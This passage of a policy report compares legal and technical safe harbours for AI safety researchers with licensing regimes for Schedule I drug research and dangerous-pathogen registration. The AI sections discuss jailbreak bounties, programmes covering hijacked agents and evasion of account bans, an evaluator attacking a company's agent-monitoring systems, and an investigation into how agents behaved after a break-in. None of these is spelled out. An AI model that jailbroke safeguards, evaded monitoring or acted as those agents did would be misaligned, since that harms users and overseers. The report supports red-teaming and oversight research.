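Fear of a ban also affects what researchers study and share. Longpre and colleagues described researchers who tested text instead of more provocative images, or showed their results only to close contacts. Their account comes from informal conversations with people who had gone ahead with safety research, so it leaves out anyone the companies' terms had deterred completely.

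### The two promises proposed in 2024

Shayne Longpre, a researcher at MIT, and his 22 co-authors asked AI companies for a legal safe harbour and a technical one. Under the legal safe harbour, a company would not sue a good-faith researcher who followed its rules for reporting flaws. It would treat her work as authorised under anti-hacking law and waive any terms of service that forbade it. If someone else sued her, the company would make it known that she had acted in good faith.

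Under the technical safe harbour, an AI company would make reasonable efforts not to penalise a tester's account. In return, the tester would report flaws promptly and keep the details confidential for an agreed period, usually 90 days. A tester who came across other people's private data would stop testing and delete it.

The promise not to ban testers is harder to keep than the promise not to sue them, because a company must distinguish researchers from attackers who send the same prompts. Longpre and colleagues suggested letting universities and nonprofits vet researchers. Each organisation would have its own access keys and be responsible for any misuse of them. The University of Michigan had already acted as an intermediary for researchers studying Meta's social media data. Alternatively, a company could keep control of access but let researchers appeal bans under published criteria,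 ideally with independent review. Vetting suits a long study better, since an appeal begins only after a ban has interrupted the work. But a company could still choose a few friendly partners, as Longpre and colleagues acknowledged.

The proposal came with a survey of seven developers: OpenAI, Google, Anthropic, Inflection, Meta, Midjourney and Cohere. None offered comprehensive protection. Existing safe harbours mostly covered traditional security flaws, such as ways of breaking into an account. Only Google and Inflection gave users any justification when they enforced their policies, and the survey found evidence of an appeals process only at OpenAI, Inflection and Midjourney. After reading a draft, OpenAI extended its safe harbour to academic research on model safety but left the limits unclear.

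More than 350 researchers and advocates signed an open letter supporting such promises. In *A Safe Harbor for AI Researchers* (2024), Klyman, Kapoor and Longpre then urged Congress to act. According to Stanford HAI's *Safeguarding Third-Party AI Research* (2025), companies' policies still did not let researchers jailbreak ChatGPT, Claude or Gemini, even to assess threats to US national security.

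### What OpenAI and Anthropic offered in 2026

OpenAI and Anthropic now invite outsiders to look for some safety flaws, mainly through bug bounties, which pay people for reporting problems. OpenAI opened a bounty for safety flaws in March (OpenAI, 2026) and turned a temporary biology bounty into a permanent private one in July (OpenAI, 2026). Anthropic launched a programme for reporting hacking-related jailbreaks in Claude Fable 5. It also lets security professionals apply for fewer restrictions on some models, according to its July account of its voluntary commitments.

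| Programme | Who can take part | What it covers | Main limit |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenAI Safety Bug Bounty | Researchers who apply | Hijacked agents, leaks of company information, ways to evade account bans | Excludes jailbreaks |
| OpenAI Bio Bounty | Applicants OpenAI accepts | "Universal" jailbreaks that defeat a set biosafety challenge, for $50,000 | Requires a non-disclosure agreement |
| Anthropic's public bug bounty | Most people outside sanctioned countries | Flaws in infrastructure and code | Excludes jailbreaks and harmful answers |
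| Anthropic's Fable 5 programme | Security researchers | Hacking-related jailbreaks | Covers no other kind of harm |
| Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program | Security professionals who apply | Legitimate security work that the filters would block | Anthropic decides who gets in |

These programmes are an improvement on 2024, but the bounties reward finding particular flaws. A tester who wants to measure how much a model helps a novice make a virus has no such flaw to submit, so a bounty gives her neither money nor clear permission. Both companies also give selected researchers free credits or other access. OpenAI runs a network of outside red-teamers too, but it chooses the members and commissions their work, which can be as little as five to ten hours a year, according to CyberScoop's *HackerOne rolls out industry framework to support ‘good faith’ AI research*.

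Anthropic's public bounty gives testers only limited protection. In the version dated 7 May 2026, Anthropic still reserved the "final and sole discretion" that Longpre and colleagues had criticised two years earlier, though it added that it would generally presume good faith in anyone who followed its guidelines. It promised not to take legal action over such research, but did not promise to keep the researcher's account open. Researchers also had to wait for written confirmation before telling anyone else about a flaw, and the policy set no deadline for giving that confirmation.

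Anthropic can change the policy at any time. The old version still applies to flaws researchers have already disclosed, but they have no such assurance about unfinished projects.

### HackerOne's standard promise

On 20 January, the bug bounty company HackerOne (2026) launched the Good Faith AI Research Safe Harbor, a promise that any of its customers can adopt. Its chief legal officer, Ilona Cohen, told CyberScoop that the Justice Department's charging policy on hacking "doesn't necessarily apply to all AI research".

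Under HackerOne's *AI Research Safe Harbor Statement*, a company agrees to treat good-faith AI research on its own systems as authorised. It gives the research a limited exemption from conflicting terms of service and will not sue or report researchers for it, even if they bypass technical protections. If someone else takes legal action against a researcher, the company will make it known that she acted in good faith if she asks it to.

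A researcher must report her work to the company while its programme is active. She must try to avoid harming anyone and use what she learns primarily to make the system or its users safer. She risks losing protection if she demands payment for her findings, takes sensitive data unnecessarily or copies the model to build a competing product.

This definition of good faith suits AI testers better than the one in HackerOne's older safe harbour for security research. The older definition protects people who act "solely" to test for or fix a security flaw. The new definition omits "solely" and covers any "unintended outcome", which can include a chatbot explaining how to make a poison. It still fits dangerous capability tests poorly, because they mainly protect people who may never use the model, such as the victims of an attack. A tester would have to argue that learning about the danger makes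 the system itself safer.

The statement also provides a legal safe harbour rather than a technical one. A researcher could argue that a company that has waived its terms cannot ban her for breaking them, but the statement contains no promise to keep her account open or hear an appeal.

HackerOne switches on the older safe harbour by default for new programmes, but a company has to opt in to the AI version, which then appears as a badge on its page. The launch announcement listed Anthropic as a HackerOne customer but named no adopters. The field for the AI safe harbour was blank in the public record of Anthropic's May policy, which suggests that Anthropic had not adopted it for that programme. The older safe harbour gives a rough idea of how far a voluntary standard can spread. In May 2026, four years after its launch, 171 of 590 HackerOne programmes had it, according to pwnkit's *2026-05-06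 HackerOne Program Audit* (2026). The audit's publisher makes an AI hacking tool and has not released its data.

### Evaluation contracts and the EU code

An evaluator who works under contract can negotiate better protection than a bounty hunter. *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* (Charnock, Williams and colleagues, 2026) examines contracts for evaluators who work inside a company with access similar to an employee's. METR, a nonprofit that tests AI models, carried out the first such assessment in March 2026, when one of its staff spent three weeks attacking Anthropic's systems for monitoring its agents. After the Hugging Face break-in, METR and another nonprofit, Redwood Research, spent six days at OpenAI investigating how the agents had behaved.

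Charnock and colleagues propose that the contract include a promise not to sue over good-faith work within an agreed scope. Under their proposal, the contract would also list the protected activities, say when protection ends, set out what happens if a court orders the evaluator to hand over documents, and preserve her right to act as a whistleblower. They argue that an evaluator who fears a lawsuit may test less or soften her conclusions.

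The scope is difficult to set because evaluators cannot predict what they will find. If an evaluator discovers that a monitoring flaw also exposes a system outside her scope, she could lose her protection by following the flaw into that system. Charnock and colleagues therefore want a procedure for requesting more access during the assessment.

A promise not to sue also has limited value if the company can suppress the report. At OpenAI, the investigators could not question the model involved, and the company could redact any non-public information beyond an agreed description of the work. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, has proposed a narrower rule, under which a company could remove material that is commercially sensitive, legally privileged, confidential to others or dangerous to security, but not a finding that merely makes it look bad. Charnock and colleagues propose adding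 a public note wherever a redaction affects the conclusions.

The EU's General-Purpose AI Code of Practice goes further than any of the American promises. It requires companies that sign its safety chapter to have qualified independent evaluators test their riskiest models, with some exceptions. Signatories also agree not to use legal means, such as lawsuits, or technical means, such as bans, to retaliate against outside evaluators who test a released model or publish their findings.

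The code protects evaluators only if they do not deliberately disrupt the service, misuse confidential user data, create a serious risk to public safety or use their findings as a threat. They must also follow the company's disclosure procedure, which normally cannot delay publication by more than 30 business days. This limit is much better for researchers than Anthropic's open-ended wait for written confirmation.

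However, the code is voluntary, and Meta declined to sign it. It protects only evaluators whom a company has accepted under its own criteria. Evaluators are not parties to the code, so if a company broke its promise, they could complain to the EU's AI Office but probably could not sue.

### What a company cannot promise

An AI company can give up its own claims, but it cannot make a crime lawful, stop a prosecutor from bringing charges or consent on behalf of anyone else. Hacking law is a partial exception, because a researcher who has the company's permission to probe its servers does not commit a hacking offence.

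The wording of the promise can affect a researcher's criminal liability. A company that adopts HackerOne's statement expressly authorises the research. Anthropic's policy promises only not to take legal action, so a prosecutor could argue that Anthropic did not consent to the access. The researcher could answer that inviting people to test its systems amounted to consent. She would probably win, but clearer wording would make that argument unnecessary.

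For the *image test*, a company's promise gives a tester almost no protection, because generating the image is still a crime. A developer that adopts HackerOne's statement may also be unable to keep its promise not to report the tester, because US providers must report apparent CSAM. The promise is more useful for lawful substitutes, such as sending disguised requests to a text filter or asking a model to undress consenting adult volunteers, which may break a usage policy without breaking the criminal law.

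For the *network test*, the developer can authorise attacks only on its own servers. OpenAI's safety bounty, for example, requires anyone who tests how OpenAI's agents behave when connected to outside tools to comply with the terms of the companies that run those tools.

A tester could look for targets among companies that run bug bounties, but their policies may not allow AI agents. Pwnkit searched the policies of the 590 HackerOne programmes for language about automated tools. It classed 131 as banning them and only two as explicitly allowing them, while 259 did not mention them. A keyword search will misread some policies, but a tester should still ask a company for permission before running an agent on its systems.

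Such promises could help most with the *laboratory test*. When the test uses a harmless virus, the main obstacle is the developer's usage policy. If an independent university repeated the trial by Hong and colleagues through ordinary accounts, dozens of novices would spend eight weeks asking how to build a virus, which the company's monitoring should detect. If the company suspended those accounts in the fifth week, the trial would be ruined. A promise not to sue would not prevent this, so the university would need to agree a technical safe harbour with the company before the trial began.

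### Why companies want to keep the final say

Companies worry that people will misuse a model and call it research. Anthropic banned 1.45 million accounts in the second half of 2025, according to its *System Trust and Reporting*. The total includes every kind of violation and does not show how many users were researchers, but a company that had to investigate each claim of good faith could face an enormous number of them. Companies also worry about security and privacy. Anyone can copy a published jailbreak until the company fixes it, and a tester who finds a flaw may reach other customers' conversations. Evaluators who work inside a company may also see trade secrets.

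Longpre and colleagues reply that a safe harbour's protection depends on how the tester behaves. A criminal who claims to be a researcher would still have to show that he reported the flaw, respected people's privacy and obeyed the law. A company could still sue him if he had not.

That answer is convincing for lawsuits but weaker for bans. A company can spend months examining the evidence before it decides whether to sue, but it has to decide whether to suspend an account while the user may be collecting instructions for a weapon. A company can therefore reasonably suspend first, provided that someone independent hears the appeal quickly. Once the danger has passed, there is much less reason for the company alone to judge whether the user acted in good faith. HackerOne similarly advises companies in its guidance not to decide alone whether a researcher acted in good faith, and not to withdraw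 protection retroactively. But this advice is not in the statement that companies adopt, so a researcher may have trouble holding them to it.

Researchers also object that companies choose their own critics. Longpre and colleagues reported a strong impression among researchers that knowing someone at OpenAI made it easier to get into its access programmes, and said that some applicants never received a reply. Even if a company acts honestly, an evaluator who hopes for another invitation has a reason to soften her criticism, and one who has signed a non-disclosure agreement may be unable to publish her findings.

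AI companies can loosen the confidentiality rules they set. Anthropic at first restricted what partners in Project Glasswing, its early-access programme for the hacking-capable model Mythos, could share about the flaws they found. It later let them inform regulators, other security teams and the press, according to The Next Web's *Project Glasswing partners can now share Mythos findings beyond the programme*. But Anthropic made that decision itself and still chose the partners.

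Charnock and colleagues propose safeguards borrowed from auditing and bank supervision. Evaluators would disclose their financial and personal ties to the company, wait before taking a job there, and receive pay that does not depend on the result. These rules would make the evaluators a company chooses more trustworthy, but they would not help critics it never chose. Those critics can still test open-weight models on their own computers, and Longpre and colleagues found that many researchers preferred Meta's Llama models for that reason. However, the public would learn little from these tests about the closed models that most people use.

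## Licences for research on Schedule I drugs and how they have failed

American and British scientists have needed a licence to study certain drugs since the early 1970s. The licence protects them well once they have it, but in Britain the wait can take up a year of a three-year grant. In the United States, one university was the only lawful grower of cannabis for research until 2021.

### What puts a drug in Schedule I

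The US Controlled Substances Act of 1970 sorts drugs into five schedules. A drug belongs in Schedule I if it has a high potential for abuse, no currently accepted medical use in the United States and no accepted safety under medical supervision. Heroin, LSD and MDMA (ecstasy) are in Schedule I, and Congress put cannabis there in 1970. Fentanyl and cocaine are in Schedule II because doctors use them, so the schedules do not simply rank drugs by danger.

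A doctor registered with the Drug Enforcement Administration (DEA), which enforces US drug law, can prescribe drugs in Schedules II to V. No ordinary professional permission covers Schedule I, so the DEA approves individual researchers to carry out specific, detailed study plans, called protocols.

A drug normally leaves Schedule I when there is good evidence that it works as a medicine, but Schedule I makes the research needed to produce that evidence slow and expensive.

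### Applying to the DEA

The table shows what a scientist must do to study a Schedule I drug. It is based mainly on *Drug Control*, a 2024 report on psilocybin (the drug in magic mushrooms) by GAO, Congress's audit office.

| Step | Who decides | What they check |
|---|---|---|
| Local approval | Her state and her institution | Varies from place to place |
| Permission to give the drug to people, if the study is a clinical trial | Food and Drug Administration (FDA) | Participants' safety and rights |
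| Application | DEA | Her qualifications, the drugs and amounts, and every location |
| Scientific review | FDA, which advises the DEA | Whether she is qualified and the protocol has merit |
| Inspection | Local DEA office | Secure storage, and the background of everyone who will handle the drug |
| Final decision | DEA | All of the above |
| Supply | DEA, through limits on manufacturers | Whether the year's quota allows the drug to be made |

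If the study is a clinical trial, the FDA looks at it twice, once for the participants' sake and once for the DEA.

Researchers pay a registration fee of $296, according to the Justice Department inspector general's *Audit of the Drug Enforcement Administration's Registration Process for Medical Practitioners* (2026). They must renew their registration every year, keep the drug locked up and maintain a complete inventory of what they hold. One research organisation told GAO that the inventory rules were not too burdensome, because laboratories keep such records anyway.

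Federal regulations allow only five to seven weeks to process an application for research on a Schedule I drug. The DEA has seven days to send the application to the health department, which has 21 days to judge the protocol, or 30 for a clinical trial. The DEA then has ten days to issue the registration. But the DEA does not send an application for scientific review until it is complete, and its officials told GAO that waiting for applicants' missing documents usually causes the longest delay. If the government misses a deadline, the researcher does not get her registration automatically. Under the regulation, reproduced in FindLaw's *Action on applications for research in Schedule I substances*, she only gets a letter about the delay. A researcher who later wants to change her protocol has to go through the same review again.

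Registration also does not guarantee that a researcher can get the drug. Each year the DEA limits how much of every Schedule I and Schedule II drug manufacturers may make. GAO's *Controlled Substances* (2015) found that the agency failed to answer manufacturers' quota applications on time in every year from 2001 to 2014. Quotas can still come late. The DEA proposed changes to the 2026 quotas, including an increase for psilocybin, on 25 November 2026 (Psychedelics Today, *Psychedelic News Briefing*, 2026), when only five weeks of the year remained to make the extra supply.

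### Applying to the Home Office

Britain's Schedule 1 is similar, but the Home Office issues the licences. Universities and hospitals do not need a licence to hold drugs in the lower schedules for research. A hospital can therefore keep heroin, which British doctors prescribe as a painkiller, without the licence it would need for psilocybin.

The Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs (ACMD), which advises the government, collected evidence on the licensing system for its report *Consideration of barriers to research part 2* (2023). Each site needs its own licence, and university researchers said getting one took about a year. One organisation had paid £3,133 for its licence, more than ten times the American fee, and £326 a year to keep it. It faced a further £1,371 if an inspector had to visit before renewal, and had spent £600 on a lockable fridge-freezer.

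An import licence is valid for three months, and if the shipment is late, the researcher has to apply again from the beginning.

The ACMD received fewer than 20 responses, from people and organisations that chose to reply, so its evidence shows what can go wrong but not how often. Nearly all respondents said the rules affected what research they did.

### Fifty years with one cannabis farm

The best-documented failure of the American system is the restricted supply of cannabis for research. In 1968 the University of Mississippi began growing cannabis for the federal government, and for more than 50 years it was the only place in the country that could lawfully grow it for research. Scientists had to obtain the crop through the National Institute on Drug Abuse, whose main interest was the harm drugs do. Until 2015, scientists without federal funding also needed approval from a separate health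 department panel, a requirement that applied to no other Schedule I drug.

The psychiatrist Sue Sisley's trial shows how these permissions could together delay research. In 2011 the FDA cleared a study of smoked cannabis for veterans with post-traumatic stress disorder, but the first veteran did not receive any until 2017. Sisley's team then complained that some of the Mississippi cannabis contained mould. They had ordered one batch with 13 per cent THC, the main intoxicating ingredient, but measured about 8 per cent.

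In the results, published in 2021, no type of cannabis in the trial worked significantly better than a placebo, but the strongest contained only about 9 per cent THC. The trial therefore provides little evidence about the stronger products that many veterans were already buying from state-licensed shops. Sisley's complaint about this mismatch was supported by a 2017 study, in which Daniela Vergara and colleagues compared the government's cannabis with products on sale in four American cities and found it weaker and less varied.

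Lyle Craker, a plant scientist at the University of Massachusetts, applied to the DEA in 2001 for permission to grow cannabis for other researchers. In 2007 an administrative law judge, who hears such cases inside the agency, recommended approving him because a second grower would be in the public interest. The DEA's deputy administrator rejected the recommendation in January 2009. She concluded that the University of Mississippi's supply was adequate and that approval would conflict with an international drug treaty. A federal appeals court upheld her decision in 2013.

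In 2016 the DEA changed its policy and invited other growers to apply. Dozens did, but the agency approved none of them for years. Part of the reason was a 2018 Justice Department opinion, secret at the time, that the existing arrangements did not comply with the treaty and that the DEA would have to take control of the crops.

Sisley's organisation, the Scottsdale Research Institute (SRI), was one of the applicants. In 2019 it went to court to make the DEA publish a notice of its application, an early step in the process. The DEA issued a general notice about cannabis growers the day before it had to answer the lawsuit, and argued that there was nothing left to decide. The institute replied that this was "not relief at all" and that Congress had set deadlines for such applications (SRI 2019). This is the institute's side of the dispute, but the dates show that the agency had done little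 before a court became involved.

The DEA announced agreements with new growers in May 2021, almost 20 years after Craker applied. The agency's own judge had found in his favour, and the agency later adopted much the same policy he had asked for. The case is strong evidence against the system because it rests on these decisions rather than on researchers' impressions.

### Counting lost research

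David Nutt, Leslie King and David Nichols made the best-known argument that drug laws have held back science. In a 2013 article in *Nature Reviews Neuroscience*, they wrote that controls on cannabis, MDMA and psychedelics had obstructed brain research and new treatments for decades. Psychiatrists had published more than 1,000 papers on psychedelic therapy by the mid-1960s, but very few appeared in the decades after governments banned the drugs.

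Nutt's group reported that its first trial of psilocybin for depression took 32 months from grant award to first dose. Nutt was also a party to the argument, since ministers had dismissed him as the ACMD's chair in 2009 after he criticised their drug policy.

The timing of the decline only partly supports the three scientists. The historian Matthew Oram has argued that research on LSD therapy was already in trouble because a 1962 law required drug companies to prove their products worked. Psychedelic therapy was hard to test in the controlled trials the FDA then expected. LSD's main manufacturer also stopped supplying it in the mid-1960s. Scheduling made a revival much harder but probably did not cause the whole collapse.

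More recent complaints come mostly from testimony. GAO interviewed two universities and two research institutes. One university said it needed a separate DEA registration for every building used in a single study. Another organisation said the process took up staff time but did little to prevent misuse, and a third said its emails to DEA headquarters bounced or went unanswered. The DEA replied that it monitored its research inbox regularly and answered quickly. Interviewees also praised a local DEA office for responding promptly and FDA staff for being friendly and helpful.

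In Britain, researchers told the ACMD that they could not run short pilot studies because the wait for a licence was longer than the study. Scientists often use pilot results to apply for larger grants, so some bigger projects may never have started. One researcher could not apply for a licence until they had a grant to pay for it. The ACMD did not count abandoned studies, and doing so would be difficult because scientists who give up before applying leave no record.

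The table shows how many research registrations were active in each financial year, according to DEA records. The second row was calculated by subtraction from GAO's figures.

| Active Schedule I research registrations | 2018 | 2019 | 2020 | 2021 | 2022 | To March 2023 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Psilocybin | 32 | 47 | 65 | 100 | 148 | 181 |
| All other Schedule I drugs | 661 | 773 | 767 | 704 | 671 | 661 |

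Psilocybin research grew more than fivefold under the old rules, so the system does not stop scientists who have money, patience and a promising drug. The FDA had encouraged this work by giving two psilocybin programmes "breakthrough" status, which speeds up the development of treatments for serious conditions. But registrations for all the other drugs were the same at the end of the period as at the start. The pandemic or a lack of funding may explain some of that stagnation, and we cannot tell from the figures how many scientists the process deterred.

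### The case for vetting every researcher

The system is mainly meant to prevent diversion, the movement of lawful drugs into illegal markets. A corrupt or careless laboratory could supply many people, since a gram of a fentanyl-like drug can contain hundreds of lethal doses. DEA officials told GAO that they require a registration for each site because someone could steal a drug while staff move it between buildings. Checks on individuals also catch problems that a university's good reputation would hide, such as an employee's record of drug offences.

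There is very little public evidence on how often people steal drugs from research sites. Even a low number of thefts would not show that the licences work, because laboratories could be safe without them.

A better test is to compare Schedule 1 with Schedule 2 in Britain. Universities and hospitals there already hold Schedule 2 drugs, such as heroin and cocaine, without a research licence, though they must follow rules on storage and records. The ACMD, whose members included a senior official from the National Crime Agency, did not think Schedule 1 drugs would be at greater risk of diversion in the same buildings under the same rules. It also understood that Germany exempts some scientific work from licensing and has had no reports of increased diversion. This evidence is not proof, but it suggests that secure storage and record-keeping prevent most diversion, at least in large institutions.

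The American authorities also supervise medical practitioners much less closely than researchers, though practitioners handle far more drugs. The Justice Department's Office of the Inspector General found that the DEA's computer system had approved about 1.5 million renewals over three years without a second review by staff. The agency had fewer than 700 investigators for more than 1.9 million practitioners and did not schedule routine investigations of them. Doctors prescribe opioids, which have caused far more deaths than research laboratories have. This comparison could justify stricter checks on doctors as easily as looser ones on scientists, but it is hard to justify inspecting a few hundred laboratories so closely by saying that diversion is the agency's overriding concern.

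A scientist who has a licence and stays within her protocol also avoids the uncertainty about prosecution that security researchers face under a charging policy, an advantage that critics tend to overlook.

### What Congress changed in 2022 and 2025

In December 2022 President Biden signed the Medical Marijuana and Cannabidiol Research Expansion Act. It gives the DEA 60 days to approve a complete application for cannabis research, move to refuse it or ask for more information. It also lets scientists change an approved study more easily, and requires the government to check every year that researchers have an adequate supply of cannabis. The Act covers only cannabis, and its effect on the number or quality of studies is still unclear. GAO's figures end less than four months after it became law.

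The second reform made research on all Schedule I drugs easier in several ways. The U.S. Congress included it in the *Halt All Lethal Trafficking of Fentanyl Act* (HALT Fentanyl Act, 2025), which also permanently placed fentanyl-related substances in Schedule I.

The most important change is a faster route for studies that already have some federal oversight. A study qualifies if the FDA has cleared the drug for trials in people, or if the health, defence or veterans' department is conducting or funding the work. A scientist who already has a Schedule I or II research registration sends the DEA a notice stating the drug, the amount, the funding or FDA number and her state's permission. She can start 30 days later without waiting for the agency to approve her protocol. If she has no such registration, the DEA must treat the notice as an application and, within 45 days, either register her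 or begin formal proceedings to refuse her.

Other changes address complaints researchers had made to GAO. One registration can now cover several sites in the same city or county if one institution controls them all. A registered scientist's colleagues can work under her registration, but the DEA can hold her responsible for what they do. She can also make small quantities of the drug for her own study. The older rules required her to set out such plans in a protocol, according to the law firm Ropes & Gray (2025). The DEA does not have to inspect her laboratory again when she adds a second drug from the same or a less restricted schedule.

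Some researchers still can't use the faster route. For example, a chemist who studies a Schedule I drug in test tubes with money from a charity has neither FDA clearance nor support from one of the three departments, so she has to use the old process. State laws also still apply.

### A deadline that the DEA missed

Congress gave the attorney general, who oversees the DEA, six months to write rules for the new system, until 16 January 2026. According to *The HALT Fentanyl Act* (2026), a guide by the advocacy group BrainFutures, the DEA had still published no rules or guidance in February, and researchers did not know how or where to send their notices. Senators from both parties pressed the Justice Department about the delay, according to Senator Heinrich's office.

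The rules for the faster research route had still not appeared by early December. The DEA's list of official notices for the second half of 2026 includes new drug bans, quotas and a rule renaming opioid clinics, but nothing on that route.

The Act took effect without the rules, so in principle a scientist can send a notice, wait 30 days and begin, but few university lawyers would let her handle a Schedule I drug on the basis of an unanswered letter. *U.S. Attorney General Misses Legal Deadline to Issue HALT Fentanyl Research Guidelines*, by Students for Sensible Drug Policy, quotes a researcher who had received no reply to such a letter and said local DEA officers seemed "largely unfamiliar" with the law. The group campaigns for drug reform and opposed the Act's new bans, but it is right that the rules are missing.

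At least one part of the Act is working. The DEA keeps adding drugs to Schedule I, and under the old rules a ban could interrupt a study already under way. A scientist who holds a Schedule I registration can now continue her study if she applies to add the new drug within 90 days. The DEA included this protection when it banned a synthetic cannabinoid in May 2026, according to PolicyRisk's *DEA Bans Bizarre Chemical*.

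The protection does not help a scientist who has never needed a Schedule I registration. She would have to stop her research and apply for one. This could soon affect psychedelics researchers, because in September the DEA proposed banning five more psychedelics. It had proposed banning the same five in 2022 but withdrew the plan after researchers and a company objected.

### Moving cannabis to Schedule III

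Rescheduling a drug would remove the Schedule I obstacles. The Justice Department has proposed moving cannabis to Schedule III, alongside ketamine and anabolic steroids. The federal health department recommended this in 2023, and in December 2025 President Trump ordered officials to speed it up. Scientists would still have to register with the DEA, but their protocols would not need the special review that Schedule I requires.

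The DEA held a hearing in 2026 on the proposal to reschedule marijuana. Opponents then asked to reopen it because a federal watchdog had found "gaps" in how the government evaluates drugs. The judge refused but allowed further written arguments (Angell, 2026, *DEA Judge Denies Marijuana Rescheduling Opponents' Request To Reopen Hearing*). Both sides had filed final briefs by 6 November, and the DEA had not published a final rule by 4 December.

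Rescheduling is a slow way to help researchers, because it deals with one drug at a time and changes the law for everyone else too. Opponents of wider cannabis use have good reason to fight rescheduling even if they don't object to research. A research exemption avoids that argument because it changes the law only for researchers.

### Britain agrees in principle

In December 2023, the UK's Advisory Council on the Misuse of Drugs recommended letting universities and hospitals study Schedule 1 drugs without a Home Office licence if they followed the rules for Schedule 2. Clinical trials with approval from the medicines regulator and an ethics committee would not need a licence either.

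Ministers took almost 19 months to respond. In the UK government's *Government response to the ACMD's report on barriers to research* (2025), they accepted both ideas "in principle". They planned to pilot the exemption for universities and hospitals, if it proved workable. For trials, they would first remove only the licence requirement for giving the drug to participants, since other bodies already supervise that stage.

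Both exemptions would have significant limits. A university would still need a licence to produce, import or export a Schedule 1 drug, and the university exemption would not cover drug companies. The ACMD had also suggested exempting "approved research organisations" of any kind, but ministers doubted that anyone could define the term tightly enough to prevent loopholes. This concern is fair because a criminal could set up a company and call it a research organisation, whereas a hospital is easy to recognise.

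In April 2026 a Home Office minister told Parliament that officials were still developing the policy and would publish further plans "in due course" (Parallel Parliament, *Drugs*, 2026). The exemptions have therefore had no measurable effect yet.

### When the licensing body's main job is enforcement

The DEA has conflicting duties to keep drugs out of illegal markets and to make sure that doctors and scientists can get enough of them. An official who approves an applicant will have to explain that decision if the scientist later sells drugs, but if the official takes two years over a harmless application, the public will probably never hear about the treatment that arrived late. This gives even honest and hard-working staff a reason to keep asking for more documents.

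The DEA also has little financial reason to hurry. Registration fees fund its entire programme against diversion and brought in more than $1.8 billion from 2022 to 2024. At $296 each, the 842 Schedule I researchers active in early 2023 would have paid about $250,000 a year, less than 0.05 per cent of average annual fee income.

Incentives only partly explain the delays. The treaty complicated the cannabis cases, and the inspector general found that almost a fifth of the posts for staff who process registrations were vacant after a hiring freeze. But the agency was slow long before the freeze. In 2014 the Justice Department's inspector general found that the DEA took a very long time to decide cases against registrants and consistently missed the few time limits it had.

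Moving licensing to another department might not be enough. The Home Office is responsible for policing as well as drug licences, but Britain's health department helped write the 2025 response, and the exemptions are still not in force. What happens when officials do nothing probably matters more. Under the FDA's system, a scientist can generally start a clinical trial 30 days after applying unless the agency stops her, whereas a scientist who applies to the DEA in the ordinary way must wait for approval.

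In 2025, Congress tried to copy the FDA's approach but left the DEA to set up the procedure. Congress could have avoided much of the trouble by putting a form and an address in the Act, or by letting scientists use the new route through the FDA until the DEA's rules were ready. Any legislature that asks an enforcement agency to license research, whether on drugs or on AI models, should assume the agency will miss its deadlines and specify in the statute what researchers may do when it does.

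## Registration for work with dangerous pathogens and how it has failed

An American laboratory may not keep anthrax bacteria, Ebola virus or dozens of other listed agents unless it registers with the federal government and the FBI checks everyone who will have access. Very few thefts have come to light under this system, but serious accidents have. Laboratory staff, an outside company and a town official, rather than the programme's inspectors, discovered the best-known failures.

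### Plague by post and anthrax letters

In 1995 Larry Wayne Harris, a laboratory technician in Ohio with links to white supremacists, bought plague bacteria by mail order. Owning them was not a crime, so prosecutors charged him with fraud over how he ordered them. The next year Congress told the health department to list dangerous agents and control their transfer. Laboratories had to register only if they transferred a listed agent, according to GAO's *High-Containment Laboratories* (2017). A scientist who kept anthrax in a freezer and never sent it anywhere did not have to tell anyone.

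In autumn 2001 someone posted letters containing anthrax spores to journalists and two senators. Five people died and 17 others fell ill. Congress then passed two laws that extended the controls to possession and use, barred certain people from access, and gave the agriculture department similar powers over diseases of animals and plants. The Centers for Disease Control and Prevention (CDC) and the agriculture department's Animal and Plant Health Inspection Service (APHIS) jointly run the resulting Federal Select Agent Program.

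### How a site and its staff get permission

Officials must review the list of select agents at least every two years. They consider how badly an agent harms people, how easily it spreads and whether doctors can treat it. According to a December 2024 rule, copied on FR Tracker, they also consider how easily someone could produce or genetically alter it. The rule removed three species of *Brucella* from the list, which had been among the most commonly registered agents.

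To register, a site tells the programme which agents it wants, who will handle them, in which rooms and for what work. Inspectors visit before the site receives a certificate. The site also appoints a "responsible official", who must make sure it follows the rules. The site needs approval to change its plans, and the programme approved 960 such changes in 2024.

The table shows the main requirements, with figures from the latest annual report of the Federal Select Agent Program, which covers 2024.

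| Requirement | What it involves | 2024 figures |
|---|---|---|
| Site registration | Inspection first, then renewal at least every three years | 230 sites registered |
| FBI check | A search of electronic records for each person, repeated every three years | 8,902 people approved at year end; 18 refused during the year |
| Tier 1 rules | Extra security for the agents most open to deliberate misuse | 119 sites |
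| Restricted experiments | Advance approval for a few types of work, such as making an agent resistant to a useful drug | Two requests, both approved |
| Transfers | Advance approval for each shipment | 231 approved |
| Inspections | Visits with or without warning | 196 |
| Incident reports | Immediate notice of a theft, loss or release | No thefts, nine losses, 273 releases |

The FBI looks only for the grounds for denying access that Congress wrote into the law, such as a serious criminal conviction, illegal drug use or unlawful presence in the country. It does not assess whether a scientist is trustworthy. Since 2012, sites with Tier 1 agents have had to assess that themselves, both before they give someone access and for as long as that person has it.

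A person who knowingly holds a select agent without registration can go to prison for up to five years. The programme can suspend or revoke a site's registration, or refer the site to investigators who can seek a fine. In 2024 it suspended or revoked no registrations and referred one site, over its inventory and records.

The largest penalties have followed cases where institutions concealed incidents. In 2006 a worker at Texas A&M University caught brucellosis from a select agent, and the university did not report it until a campaign group requested its records the following year. The CDC suspended the university's select agent research, and in 2008 the university paid a $1 million penalty.

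Federal laboratories have faced less risk of punishment. By 2016, the CDC had referred 68 cases to the health department's inspector general, who found violations in 30. Five of the ten organisations that received notices of violation were federal, but no federal agency had paid a fine, according to Azizi Search's *Select Agent Program*.

### What the incident figures mean

A "release" is any exposure at work or any escape past the laboratory's first barriers, so a needle injury or a bite from an infected animal counts. It does not usually mean that a pathogen has escaped from a building.

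Of the 273 releases in 2024, 190 happened at unregistered sites, such as hospital laboratories that unexpectedly found a select agent in a patient's sample. These sites accounted for 876 of the 945 people who received medical checks or treatment afterwards. Nobody fell ill. All nine losses were referred to the FBI. The site later found the missing material in one case, and poor record-keeping caused the other eight.

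Reported releases have increased since 2018, when official figures published by Judicial Watch showed 193. But unregistered sites account for 63 of the 80 extra reports. The totals do not show whether the increase reflects more accidents, more infected patients or more willingness to report.

### Three discoveries in the summer of 2014

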